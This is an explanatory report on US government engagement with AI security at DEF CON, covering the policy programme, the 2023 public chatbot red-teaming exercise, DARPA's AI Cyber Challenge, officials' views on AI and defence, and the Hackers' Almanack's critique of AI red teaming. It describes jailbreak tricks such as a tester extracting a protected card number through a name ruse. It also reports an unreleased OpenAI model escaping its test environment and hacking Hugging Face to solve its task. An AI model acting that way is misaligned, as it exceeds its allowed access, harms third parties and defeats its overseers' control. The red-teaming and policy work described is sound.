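# Government engagement on AI security at DEF CON: the policy programme, DEF CON Franklin and the Hackers' Almanack

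## DEF CON and its policy programme

Jeff Moss founded DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, in 1993. There, "hacker" means anyone who takes technology apart to see how it works and fails, so attendees include professional security testers, students, academics and a growing number of civil servants. DEF CON 34 ran from August 6 to 9, 2026.

Black Hat, a commercial security conference that Moss also founded, takes place in the same city just before DEF CON. More than 23,000 people reportedly attended Black Hat in 2026, and DEF CON has grown to the same size, according to S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026). Companies use Black Hat to sell security products to other companies. Anyone can buy a DEF CON badge at the door for $520 in cash, according to DEF CON's *Call for Hosts* (2026). Huntress' *From Black Hat to DEF CON*, a security vendor's account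 of the 2026 week, reports that every seller at Black Hat was advertising "agentic" products, that almost nobody defined the term, and that the talk about AI at DEF CON went deeper.

Much of DEF CON happens in its villages, volunteer-run areas that each cover one subject, such as AI, voting machines or lockpicking. Huntress counted almost 40 of them in 2026. Visitors can handle the equipment and ask experts basic questions, which suits officials with no technical training. The number of sessions is a drawback for these officials. Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) counted 874 sessions across 61 tracks and villages at DEF CON 33 (2025), and estimated that one person could attend at most a tenth of them.

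Governments write rules for software, medical devices and election equipment, but many of the people who know how those things break work outside government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Putting the DC in DEF CON and Other Cybersecurity Events*, written in 2023 by one of the policy programme's organisers, gives this as the reason officials put up with the paperwork for a work trip to Las Vegas. Relations used to be cooler, and regulars once played "Spot the Fed", trying to pick out government agents in the crowd. Huntress reported that by 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian agency for cyber defence, were fixtures at DEF CON.

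Hackers have their own reason to talk to officials, because their research can put them at legal risk. Probing a system for flaws looks much the same whether the person means to fix the system or steal from it, and American law depends largely on whether they have permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sends staff attorneys to the convention because of this risk, and EFF (2026) invited anyone with legal concerns about a talk or sensitive research to write to them.

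### How Policy @ DEF CON works

Policy @ DEF CON is the convention's official programme for bringing hackers and policymakers together, and attendees often call its room the Policy Village. It started in 2019 and at first served partly to guide officials around the convention. For the online convention of 2020, DEF CON (2020) offered officials advance registration, a daily pocket schedule, invitations to roundtables and one-to-one virtual tours. By DEF CON 30 (2022), the programme filled two rooms for three days. That year's statement of purpose, *Policy@DEFCON*, called for hackers to join the conversation "before decisions are made, not after policies are implemented".

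The timing matters because rules get harder to change as they advance. A legislative aide still drafting a definition can change a word after one good conversation. Once the law is in force, the same change takes an amending bill, a new rulemaking or a lawsuit.

A small group runs the programme. In 2022 DEF CON named four forum accounts as authorities on its content, including that of Beau Woods, a security researcher known for his work with the volunteer safety initiative I Am The Cavalry. The organiser who wrote the 2023 essay worked with the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which also houses the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for better legal protection for researchers. Some of the organisers therefore have a legislative agenda, which they acknowledge openly. Their experience of rulemaking is useful, but visiting officials should not treat the participants as a neutral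 sample of hacker opinion.

Outsiders can propose sessions for the policy programme. *DEF CON 34 Calls for Content are OPEN!*, a post by the forum moderator sleestak, announced a call for policy content separate from those for villages, contests and parties. The policy call accepted talks, interviews, panels and interactive sessions of 25, 50 or 80 minutes, according to *Policy @ DEF CON* (2026), a summary site that draws on the convention's public pages.

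The same site reproduces the programme's figures for DEF CON 30: five main-stage talks, 28 roundtables, nine evening lounges and ten hours of online content. Of the presenters and moderators, 22 percent came from abroad. The timetable that DEF CON posted during the convention lists only 21 daytime sessions and seven lounges, plus short evening debates called "Chaotic Gavel Battles". The higher totals may include late additions or reflect a looser definition of a roundtable.

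Main-stage talks reach the biggest audience, and in 2023 they included a panel on the legal defence of security researchers. Roundtables are for working on a single problem with the people who face it, and the 2022 subjects included ransomware, election security and the supply chain of open-source software. Newcomers can take short courses, such as "U.S. Cyber Policy 101" in 2023. On the same day as that course, the Hacking Policy Council's Harley Geiger taught security professionals how to submit official comments on proposed regulations. Of the weekend's sessions, this one had the clearest path to a visible result, because US agencies generally publish the comments they receive, and anyone can later compare them with the final rule.

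"Meet the Feds" sessions come earlier in the process. In 2022, researchers held short discussions with new senior staff from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy in the White House. DEF CON's *Meet the Feds* describes "casual, close conversations" as a way to start relationships that would later improve federal policy, and nobody was expected to settle anything that day.

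The policy programme runs crisis simulations in which hackers play the role of officials. In Operation Horizon Veil, which DEF CON ran in 2025, players led a country, a charity or an international institution through radiation panic, cyber sabotage and mass displacement. They played ten turns remotely over the messaging service Slack, drafting emergency policies and negotiating alliances on incomplete information, then met in Las Vegas for a live diplomatic forum. The programme has also run policy versions of capture-the-flag, the standard hacker contest in which players solve puzzles for points. The puzzles in these versions concern disclosure, governance and the limits on what institutions can do.

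The evening lounges are off the record. Hosts in 2022 included Leonard Bailey, a cybercrime lawyer at the US Department of Justice, and, the following night, DDoSecrets, a group that publishes leaked documents. An official can admit that a draft rule is weak, and a researcher can describe a test that may have crossed a legal line, which neither would do on camera. But there is no transcript, so if an official later rewrites a clause because of something a hacker told them, the public record may not show it. A count of nine lounges therefore measures activity rather than influence. Any claim about their influence rests on the recollections of people who were there, most of whom chose to come because they already believed in the exercise.

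One part of the programme, the Cyber Contingencies Survey, produces data by asking invited experts about geopolitical cyber scenarios. It covered 14 scenarios in its first year, and *Policy @ DEF CON* reports 21 responses from 52 invitations. That 40 percent response rate is respectable, but 21 people is a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from a large body of experts, a finding that half of them expected some event would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and the 31 who did not reply may think differently from those who did. The organisers plan to repeat the survey annually and compare the years, but two samples of this size would have to differ by roughly 30 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. For now, the survey is a fair guide to what a small group of specialists worries about,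 but it gives a poor estimate of how likely those events are.

### How AI entered the programme

No session title in the DEF CON 30 timetable mentions AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and AI entered the policy programme at DEF CON 31 (2023) through a social event. DEF CON's *Happy Hour* invited hackers, policymakers and AI experts to join the Hacking Policy Council and the AI Village on Friday evening to discuss, among other things, "whether it is a hacking crime to lie to AI".

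Two years later, AI had moved into the daytime programme. DEF CON's announcement of the policy track for DEF CON 33 listed AI governance first, ahead of cross-border data sharing and election security. A promotional video for the track also mentioned AI security, according to *Policy Preview*. Such announcements show which topics the organisers thought would attract people, but they provide little evidence of what anyone learned.

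At DEF CON 34 the Policy Village held panels with people from frontier AI laboratories, which build the most capable models. Huntress wrote that these discussions "pulled real crowds", though it gave no numbers. It also wrote that people in the corridors were asking less about whether hackers could break a system and more about who was responsible when it went wrong. On the Sunday, EFF ran "Tactical Advocacy" in the same room, a 90-minute session on campaigning rather than AI in particular.

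The most prominent debate about AI rules that year was AI Village's keynote panel on the main stage, "What is the Right Balance of Rules for Defenders & Adversaries?" The panelists were the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Heather Adkins of Google, and Emanuel Gawrieh, a Google engineer who co-chairs the village, moderated. They discussed dual-use AI, meaning models that can find flaws both for people who patch them and for people who exploit them. AI Village's *Navigating the future of Dual-Use AI at DEFCON 34* (2026) promised an account of how teams test a model before release and of the security trade-offs between release strategies.

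Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had made the issue urgent. S&P Global reported fears that it would lead to more vulnerability disclosures than anyone could fix. A company that restricts such a model gives more time to the defenders it admits. Small firms and independent researchers without access don't get that benefit, and they fall behind if attackers find another way to the same capability. DEF CON is a good place for this argument because hackers have direct experience of both positions. However, the panel was about rules and included nobody who makes public rules.

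Schneier has since given a broader reason for lawmakers to want hackers' help. *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world* (Schneier, 2026) argues that AI systems are learning to exploit loopholes in tax law and finance as well as in software, without malicious intent, simply by doing what people ask. If that is right, lawmakers will need to look for unintended uses of a rule while drafting it, as hackers habitually do.

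### Whether tricking an AI model can break the law

The happy-hour question about lying to AI has no complete answer. For example, a researcher with an ordinary account might tell a chatbot that she is a nurse in an emergency, and the chatbot might give her drug information that its developer trained it to withhold.

Under the CFAA, the issue is whether she exceeded her authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do so by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing access they already have. Her lie is therefore probably not hacking, since she typed into the same box as every other customer. The case looks different if her trick makes an AI agent hand over another customer's files or run commands on the company's servers, because those areas were closed to her. The Court also left open whether a contract alone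 can put an area off limits, so she faces some risk if the terms of service forbid such tricks.

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has reduced that risk by directing federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, meaning testing that aims to improve security and avoids harm. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy concerns security flaws. Much AI red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to bring out harmful or insecure behaviour, tests for other problems, such as racial bias, dangerous advice or worse job recommendations for women, which can occur in a model that has no security flaw.

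Copyright law has the same gap. Chatbot software is copyrighted, so a researcher who gets around a login or another access control could in principle violate Section 1201. The US Copyright Office reviews exemptions to that section every three years, and one exemption already covers good-faith security research. In the review that ended in 2024, the Hacking Policy Council supported a further exemption for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI, including bias and harmful output. The council's *What We Do* describes the wider aim of a more favourable legal environment for AI red teaming as well as older kinds of hacking.

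The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important but found that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from Section 1201, so an exemption would not remove them. This reasoning is somewhat reassuring for researchers because it suggests that copyright law was never their main obstacle, but they still have no written protection to show a company's lawyers. The next review should end in 2027.

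In the meantime, much depends on what each company permits. In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that connects companies with outside hackers, launched standard terms that organisations can use to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and promise testers legal protection. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes the terms as an industry framework, so they help only where a company adopts them.

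Company policies can be restrictive. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and allows researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove the flaw exists. A study of bias would be hard to fit within that definition. OpenAI commissions its red-team work and chooses who does it, and some of those people contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can, however, apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse.

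The Hacking Policy Council is still seeking further protection for good-faith security research. In a recent statement on the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law website, *Securing Super Intelligence Requires Protecting Good-Faith Security Research*, it urged a task force that was just starting work to protect legitimate research in its recommendations and to consult the people who do it.

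## What government officials do at DEF CON on AI

Federal agents went to DEF CON for years before it had a policy programme. In a friendly game called "Spot the Fed", attendees who identified an agent won a T-shirt, and the agent usually got one too. The game was based on the assumption that the government had come to watch.

Jack Poulson's *When counterculture and empire merge* recalls that Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), gave a keynote at DEF CON in 2012. He asked the hackers to help secure the country's networks and denied that the NSA kept files on millions of Americans. In June 2013, documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Moss then asked federal staff to take a "time-out" and stay away from DEF CON 21. Alexander spoke at Black Hat that summer instead, and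 hecklers interrupted him.

Relations recovered over the next few years. In 2019 Moss shared an opening panel with Christopher Krebs, CISA's first director. According to Inside Cybersecurity, they said DEF CON was working with the Department of Homeland Security on a way for hackers to report flaws without dealing directly with the government. By 2023 officials could joke about the old game. Synack's *Postcards from Hacker Summer Camp 2023* (2023) quotes Kemba Walden, the acting National Cyber Director, saying that she was not playing it. By then Moss had begun to worry that officials would stop asking hackers for advice if the advice turned out to be bad.

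### Backing a public test of chatbots

On May 4, 2023, the White House announced that leading AI companies would let the public test their models at DEF CON 31 that August. AI Village hosted the event, called the Generative Red Team, with the nonprofits Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

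The White House wanted testing that neither the government nor the developers controlled. It announced that the results would inform researchers and the public, and that companies could use them to fix their models. It also tied the exercise to two sets of voluntary federal guidelines, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, came to Las Vegas to see it.

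Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to invent a political fact, make an arithmetic mistake or reveal a secret. The platform hid which company had made each model. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and judges awarded points. One student, Ben Bowman, got a credit card number that a model was supposed to protect. NPR reported that he told the model his name was the number on file, then asked it what his name was. This method took no programming, so people with no security background could contribute.

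The 2,244 participants included about 220 students whom the organisers had brought in, many of them from community colleges. Participants held 17,469 conversations with the models, and the judges accepted 2,702 of these as successful attacks, according to Humane Intelligence's 2024 report. This 15.5 percent success rate does not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because participants were trying to cause failures and chose which challenges to attempt, and some challenges were much easier than others. The results do show that a large group of mostly inexperienced testers could produce thousands of documented failures in a weekend.

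An effect on policy is harder to show. On July 21, three weeks before DEF CON, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share red-team results with the government, and the full report on the DEF CON exercise came out only after that. The White House had therefore settled on red teaming before it had much data from Las Vegas. The event may have helped show officials that public testing was practical, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

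### Paying for AI that repairs software

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, used DEF CON for its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which offered prizes for systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA was most interested in open-source code, which anyone may use. Power grids, hospitals and banks run on it, though often only a few volunteers maintain it. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) joined as a partner because hospitals depend on this code.

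DARPA's organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. Each team's system received the source code and had to prove that a flaw was real by finding an input that made the program crash or misbehave, then write a patch. The organisers reran the program to check that the patch stopped the attack and that the program still worked. Most teams combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest with access to their technology.

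At the semifinal, held at DEF CON 32 (2024), about 40 teams' systems found 22 planted flaws, a little over a third of the total, and patched 15. Team Atlanta's system also found a flaw that nobody had planted in SQLite, a database program that runs on most of the world's phones. This was better evidence of practical value than finding any of the planted flaws, because contest organisers may unknowingly plant flaws that machines find easily. Seven teams each received $2 million and went on to the final.

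The finalists did much better at DEF CON 33 (2025), where they found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. Nextgov/FCW's *In pitch to hacker community, Trump's NSC cyber lead says AI key* reported an average patching time of 45 minutes, by DARPA's analysis. That is very fast, but the average can include only flaws that the systems patched. It also leaves out the slowest part of the work in practice, which is waiting for maintainers to review and release a patch and for users to install it.

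Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. A photograph in Goldman (2025) shows Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of health, and Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, congratulating the team. According to the contest page *DEF CON 33*, DARPA also arranged an exhibit where visitors could meet the finalists and hear talks by staff from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

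AIxCC has had more lasting results than any other government AI project at DEF CON. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, so anyone can test them or build on them. But DARPA chose the goal and wrote the rules before the teams arrived, so the contest shows that the government can buy useful research from hackers without showing that hackers can change officials' minds.

Military agencies have sponsored other contests. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* describes one, paid for by the US Space Force, in which the target was a real satellite in orbit. In 2025 the US Army held a contest for AI data fusion, the combining of information from many sensors and databases into a single picture. The company Hoplynk won, according to Poulson, who is critical of the convention's military ties. Some attendees who are happy to repair software for the government do not want to help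 it fight. The Army contest raised this objection, which AIxCC largely avoided, because data fusion can help a gunner find targets as well as help a medic find casualties.

### Explaining policy to hackers

Most officials come to DEF CON to speak. CISA's *DEF CON* (2024) lists five sessions with speakers from the agency at DEF CON 32. Its director, Jen Easterly, appeared on the main stage with Moss. Christine Lai, who worked on AI security research there, joined an 80-minute panel in the Policy Village on how hackers support efforts to secure AI systems. That afternoon she spoke in the AI Village about education and jobs. The other sessions covered open-source software and medical technology. Only one of the five had AI in its title, although the White House had made AI the main attraction the year before.

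Former officials also speak at DEF CON, but unlike serving officials, they no longer make policy. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until early 2024, spoke there that summer and again in 2025. He joined OpenAI's board after leaving the agency and before his first talk. In 2025 he also briefed reporters privately as head of Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security. Poulson wrote that the institute had been arguing that a Chinese company's use of language models marked a new stage in government-aligned propaganda. Reporters who cover such a briefing should mention that he is a former general, holds a university post and sits on an AI company's board.

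The clearest statement on AI by a serving official came at DEF CON 33, where Alexei Bulazel said that AI would be "more advantageous for defenders than offense". Bulazel was the senior director for cyber at the National Security Council, which advises the president, and had presented his own security research at earlier DEF CONs.

Bulazel argued mainly that AI would reduce the cost and skill needed to find and fix software flaws. Finding flaws in a router's software used to require a team of experts, which few companies could afford. With a good model, he said, a company could feed in the source code, get a list of flaws and have the model write the patches. Developers with no security training could check their code as they wrote it. He accepted that AI would also help attackers write malicious software faster, but doubted they would keep pace with the defenders.

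There is another reason to think he might be right. A company has its product's source code, while an attacker often has only the finished program, which is harder to analyse. If the company removes a flaw before selling the product, no attacker can use it. The AIxCC results, announced that same weekend, showed machines doing this kind of work.

But attackers also have advantages. They need only one flaw that works, and they don't have to wait for anyone's approval. The maker of Bulazel's router may produce a patch in 45 minutes, but many people never update their routers. Once a patch is public, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then target anyone who hasn't installed the patch. AI speeds up that comparison too.

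### Testing the claim that AI favours defenders

People already disagreed about AI when Bulazel spoke. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported from closed sessions at Black Hat and DEF CON that the disagreement was mainly about how much AI tools would improve over the next year. At the time, models were poor at some kinds of judgement, and attackers needed money to run groups of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

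In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run that they completed, which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so money is no longer much of an obstacle for an attacker with access to such a model.

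Those results came from conditions unusually favourable to an attacker. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The test also measured only attackers, whereas Bulazel's claim compares attackers with defenders. Still, he had told the audience that AI would remove the need for "an elite team of government-trained hackers", and the institute has shown that this is also true of breaking in.

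On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers used cheap open models or bought illegally resold access. Their methods were faster and more persistent but not new, and the centre said good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

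This finding partly supports Bulazel, because AI has not yet given ordinary criminals a form of attack that defenders don't know how to stop. But it also shows a weakness in his argument, since many organisations do not follow good practice and AI lets attackers reach more of them. A tool that finds more flaws is of little help to a hospital whose only technician is already overworked.

Others in industry and government moved towards the pessimistic view during 2026. Rob Joyce and Dave Luber, both former NSA cybersecurity directors, warned that AI could sharply reduce the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack (Jamison, 2026, *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations*). Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said AI had already shifted the balance towards attackers. CyberScoop reported that more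 than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, called for a surge of AI-powered defence while a narrow "defenders' window" remained open. Many of these companies sell defensive products, so they have a commercial reason to describe the need as urgent.

Defenders have been finding many more flaws too. *Vulns + AI = Oh My! From Sandbox Escapes to Record Patches* (2026), a notice for an online discussion by the Institute for Security and Technology, cited a record number of patches from Microsoft in July. Bulazel predicted roughly this, but every patch also creates work for the people who must install it.

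The evidence so far leans against his prediction. He was right that AI would make it easy to find and repair flaws, but attackers have benefited from the same change, and there is little sign that they are falling behind. His view could still prove correct in the longer term, especially for new software that developers check with AI before release and for products that update themselves. Old equipment that nobody updates will remain a problem even if the models improve greatly.

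### Officials at DEF CON 34

The FBI, the NSA and CISA now regularly attend DEF CON, but there is little public record of what their staff said about AI agents at DEF CON 34. Some may have discussed the subject in off-the-record sessions, but the best-documented official remarks on AI that week were at Black Hat.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, opened Black Hat on the Tuesday before DEF CON. He said that the White House understood the growing concern about AI safety but wanted to work with companies. CIO Dive (2026) reported that he warned that very prescriptive rules might be obsolete within 48 hours and preferred a flexible structure for industry and government to share information. WeLiveSecurity (2026) reported that a panel of mainly senior US officials followed.

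The 48-hour warning applies to some rules more than others. A law that listed forbidden model features could go out of date very quickly, but a requirement for companies to report break-ins by their AI agents would last longer because it would not depend on how any particular model worked.

Also at Black Hat, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI explained how such a break-in had just happened. One of the company's unreleased models had escaped from its test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas* (Whittaker, 2026), the model was trying to solve the technical challenge it had been given. This detailed public account of an AI agent attacking a real company came from the developer rather than a government investigator.

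Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department prosecutor who hosted a DEF CON lounge in 2022 while still at the department, spoke that week at BSides Las Vegas, a smaller community conference. He described more than a decade of work inside the department to reform its approach to hacking law. Whittaker wrote that the effort owed much to researchers who had sought out prosecutors. This is some of the best testimony that contact between hackers and officials can change policy, although it concerns hacking law in general rather than AI specifically. Bailey did not expect Congress to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act soon. When taking questions, he discussed who might be held accountable when an AI system carries out an attack.

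Cairncross spoke about AI again at a summit in September, after the Las Vegas conferences. He said that AI was exposing old security flaws rather than creating new ones, and that governments were "buying time" (Starks, 2026, *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). That is more cautious than Bulazel's position a year earlier. By November Cairncross was leaving the government after clashing with other officials over AI security, Geller (2026) reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*.

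Departures like this one are a serious weakness of informal engagement. A researcher may meet an official at "Meet the Feds" and spend a year getting to know them, and then the official may leave or lose influence. Written comments and published test results remain available to the next official.

### Members of Congress

Members of Congress have asked for help at DEF CON, but their best-documented visits predate the generative AI boom and dealt mostly with elections. At DEF CON 27 in 2019, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, called well-meaning hackers "absolutely irreplaceable", according to Fox News' *Uncle Sam wants hackers to help it bolster US national security*. He wanted them to press the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, to act on election security.

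Two members of the House, James Langevin and Ted Lieu, joined a panel at the same convention with Jane Harman, a former member. They urged the audience to take part in unfinished work on elections and cybersecurity, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Current, former lawmakers urge 'hacker' community to engage with Congress*. Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, later became one of the leading voices on AI in Congress and co-chaired a House task force on it in 2024. No public evidence connects his work on AI with what he heard in Las Vegas.

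The record on AI itself is thin, partly because congressional staff seldom speak publicly. To trace an AI provision back to DEF CON, a researcher would probably need a staff member to say where the idea came from, or dated drafts showing that the text changed after the convention.

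## DEF CON Franklin and the Hackers' Almanack

DEF CON Franklin, a joint project of the convention and the University of Chicago's Cyber Policy Initiative, records some of what hackers tell officials in Las Vegas, most of which is never written down. Each February it publishes the Hackers' Almanack, which gives policy advice based on selected research from the previous August's convention. The project's other arm sends volunteers to help small water utilities defend themselves against hackers.

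Jake Braun founded Franklin with Moss. Braun was acting principal deputy national cyber director at the White House until mid-2024 and now runs the Cyber Policy Initiative at the university's Harris School of Public Policy. InfoconDB's *DEF CON Franklin Project* (2024) lists the launch as a 20-minute talk at DEF CON 32 on August 9, 2024. Braun told Michigan Public (2025) that he was worried about Chinese hackers who had planted malware in American water utilities, ready to cut off supplies in a conflict over Taiwan. According to The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector*, he had earlier co-founded DEF CON's Voting Machine Hacking Village, so he knew how many attendees would volunteer for public work.

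The project is named after Benjamin Franklin, who started a volunteer fire brigade and published *Poor Richard's Almanack*. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of craigslist's creator, funds it, and the Harris School provides research support. Braun also heads Cambridge Global Advisors, a consulting firm that works on national security, and the Almanack gives advice in that field.

### How a talk gets into the Almanack

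To find material for the Almanack, Braun had a team of graduate students go from village to village at DEF CON 32 asking who was doing the most interesting work, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2024). The following year, DEF CON Franklin also invited the public to suggest talks with policy implications. In Forcepoint's *Bridging Hackers and Government*, a podcast interview from May 2026, Braun said he listens to 20 or 30 percent of the talks after the convention, and that many of his colleagues do the same. If he was counting all 874 sessions at DEF CON 33, he would have listened to roughly 175 to 260. The first edition featured a dozen talks, including Braun's own about the Franklin volunteers.

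Adam Shostack, a security consultant and affiliate professor at the University of Washington, edited both editions (Shostack + Friends, *The DEF CON 33 Hackers Almanack*, 2026). For the first edition, a small team of technologists and student volunteers drafted the text, and featured speakers reviewed and corrected it. The team then added its own "policy takeaways". A chapter can therefore contain both the speaker's opinion and the editors', and in the AI chapter they differ.

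Braun told Forcepoint that he chooses among the talks by asking whether a hack is merely clever or has real consequences for society. Franklin's website does not give any selection criteria. The team normally leaves out talks that aren't technical, but it made an exception for a project that copied the art in Ukrainian museums after the Russian invasion. Braun decided to include a talk on storing data in human DNA before he knew which chapter it would fit.

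This method produces a lively report, but officials cannot tell from it which of the convention's findings matter most. A subject may be missing because the hackers found nothing or because Braun did not hear the talk. A published list of the talks the team considered would help.

### "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit"

The first edition of the Hackers' Almanack came out on February 6, 2025. Its AI chapter drew on AI Village's second Generative Red Team, held at DEF CON 32. The 2023 exercise had given points for making chatbots misbehave. The second paid for reports that were useful to a model's makers, and the makers gave participants feedback as they worked. Nearly 500 people took part, and the village paid $7,850 to 48 of them, an average of about $164 each. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

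Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village and ran both exercises, concluded that the focus on red teaming was "missing the forest for the trees". He argued that whether an output is a flaw depends on what the model is for. A chatbot that writes a program to search a network for weak passwords is working as intended if it is sold to security testers, but not if it is sold as a homework helper. Testers therefore need a statement of the model's purpose. Developers publish descriptions called model cards that should include one, but Cattell wrote that most of these cards don't.

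Evaluations do not fill the gap, because they test for problems that somebody has already thought of. Red teaming, in its original sense, is a search for problems that nobody has thought of yet. Cattell pointed out that when governments ask companies to "red team" a model, they mostly get evaluations. He also argued that no team at a company, university or regulator could write enough tests to cover everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do.

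Software companies cannot foresee every flaw either, so many run disclosure programmes through which outsiders report flaws, and some pay bounties for these reports. Cattell wants AI developers to connect such programmes to their model cards and evaluations. The card would state what the model should and should not do, and the evaluations would test whether it complies. Outsiders would report failures in the model or the evaluations, and the developer would correct whichever was at fault.

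A report would need statistics as well as an account of what happened, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. One forbidden answer in 10,000 attempts may be tolerable, while one in ten shows that a safeguard is too weak. Cattell accepts that people will always find ways to break these models and wants each break to be "expensive and short lived".

*The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* compares the integration it calls for with Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that has given software flaws unique reference numbers since 1999. The numbers let a researcher, a vendor and a customer know that they are discussing the same flaw. AI flaws would be harder to number because somebody would first have to decide what counts as a single flaw. A software flaw sits in particular lines of code, but hundreds of differently worded prompts may exploit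 one weakness in a model, and the developer may change the model overnight.

### The case for red teaming

The chapter's title is much stronger than Cattell's own view. He runs a red-teaming event, and he wrote that hackers "paid with bounties, can do an amazing job" at it. He would keep red teaming as one part of a developer's work before release. Even the editors, in their summary, warn only against relying on red teaming alone. "AI red teaming is not enough" would have been a fairer title, though it would have drawn less attention. Cattell is listed among the speakers who reviewed the report, so he may have been happy with the joking title.

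Braun later defended the title on different grounds. He told Forcepoint that nobody could define what a red team was attacking, whether the app on a phone, the data centre, the model itself or its training data. A careful test plan can specify the target. The problem Cattell raised is harder to solve, because a developer that sells one model for thousands of purposes may not want to say exactly what the model is for.

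The editors' own remedy was "secure by design", a CISA campaign to make manufacturers prevent flaws before they sell a product. They compared it to when safety experts stopped blaming drivers for every crash and began to look at the cars. They also disagreed with Cattell about regulation. He liked the law on medical devices for being, as he described it, vague about testing before release and detailed about disclosure afterwards. The editors replied that the Food and Drug Administration has 48 pages of guidance on cybersecurity in those devices, much of it about design.

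Secure by design works best when engineers know a design that prevents the flaw. The Almanack gives the example of TRACTOR, a DARPA project that aims to translate old C programs into Rust. Rust prevents whole classes of memory errors, so programmers don't have to find them one by one. The editors then ask, "Where is the TRACTOR of AI?" They name no design that stops a chatbot from inventing facts or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document, which weakens their own advice. Without such a design, developers have to find many failures by attacking their own models.

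Red teaming can also supply some of the definitions that Cattell says are missing. He reported that participants in the second exercise wrote better evaluations on security topics than the existing ones, but he gave no figures for the comparison. Before DEF CON 33, AI Village announced a third exercise with the words "AI red teaming is broken". It blamed the small size of the teams and proposed having far more people do red teaming.

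Also at DEF CON 33, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, proposed a common format for red-team reports. Testers would record their expertise, the time and money they spent, the model version, the safeguards in place and what they counted as success. In its account of the talk, *DEF CON 33*, HackerOne argues that red teaming is valuable when it produces consistent results that policymakers can act on. HackerOne sells such testing, but the argument is sound. A common format would address most of Braun's complaint, but it would address Cattell's only if testers also had to record what the model was for.

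### Whether AI flaws should stay secret until fixed

Cattell's proposal depends on coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher privately reports a flaw to the maker and allows time for a fix. In an appendix to the same edition, Shostack doubts that this practice suits AI.

He explains that the delay protects bystanders. If Moss found a flaw in Microsoft's Windows Server and published the details, every company using the product would be in slightly more danger. If he tells Microsoft first, those companies can install a patch before attackers learn about the flaw. This works when the maker responds, as SQLite's developers did when they released a fix about a week after hearing of a flaw that an AIxCC team had found. But Shostack also describes an insurer whose benefits website displayed full social security numbers. A researcher noticed and told the company and the state insurance commissioner,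 but months later neither had fixed it. Going to the press might have forced the insurer to act, but it would also have shown thieves where to find the numbers.

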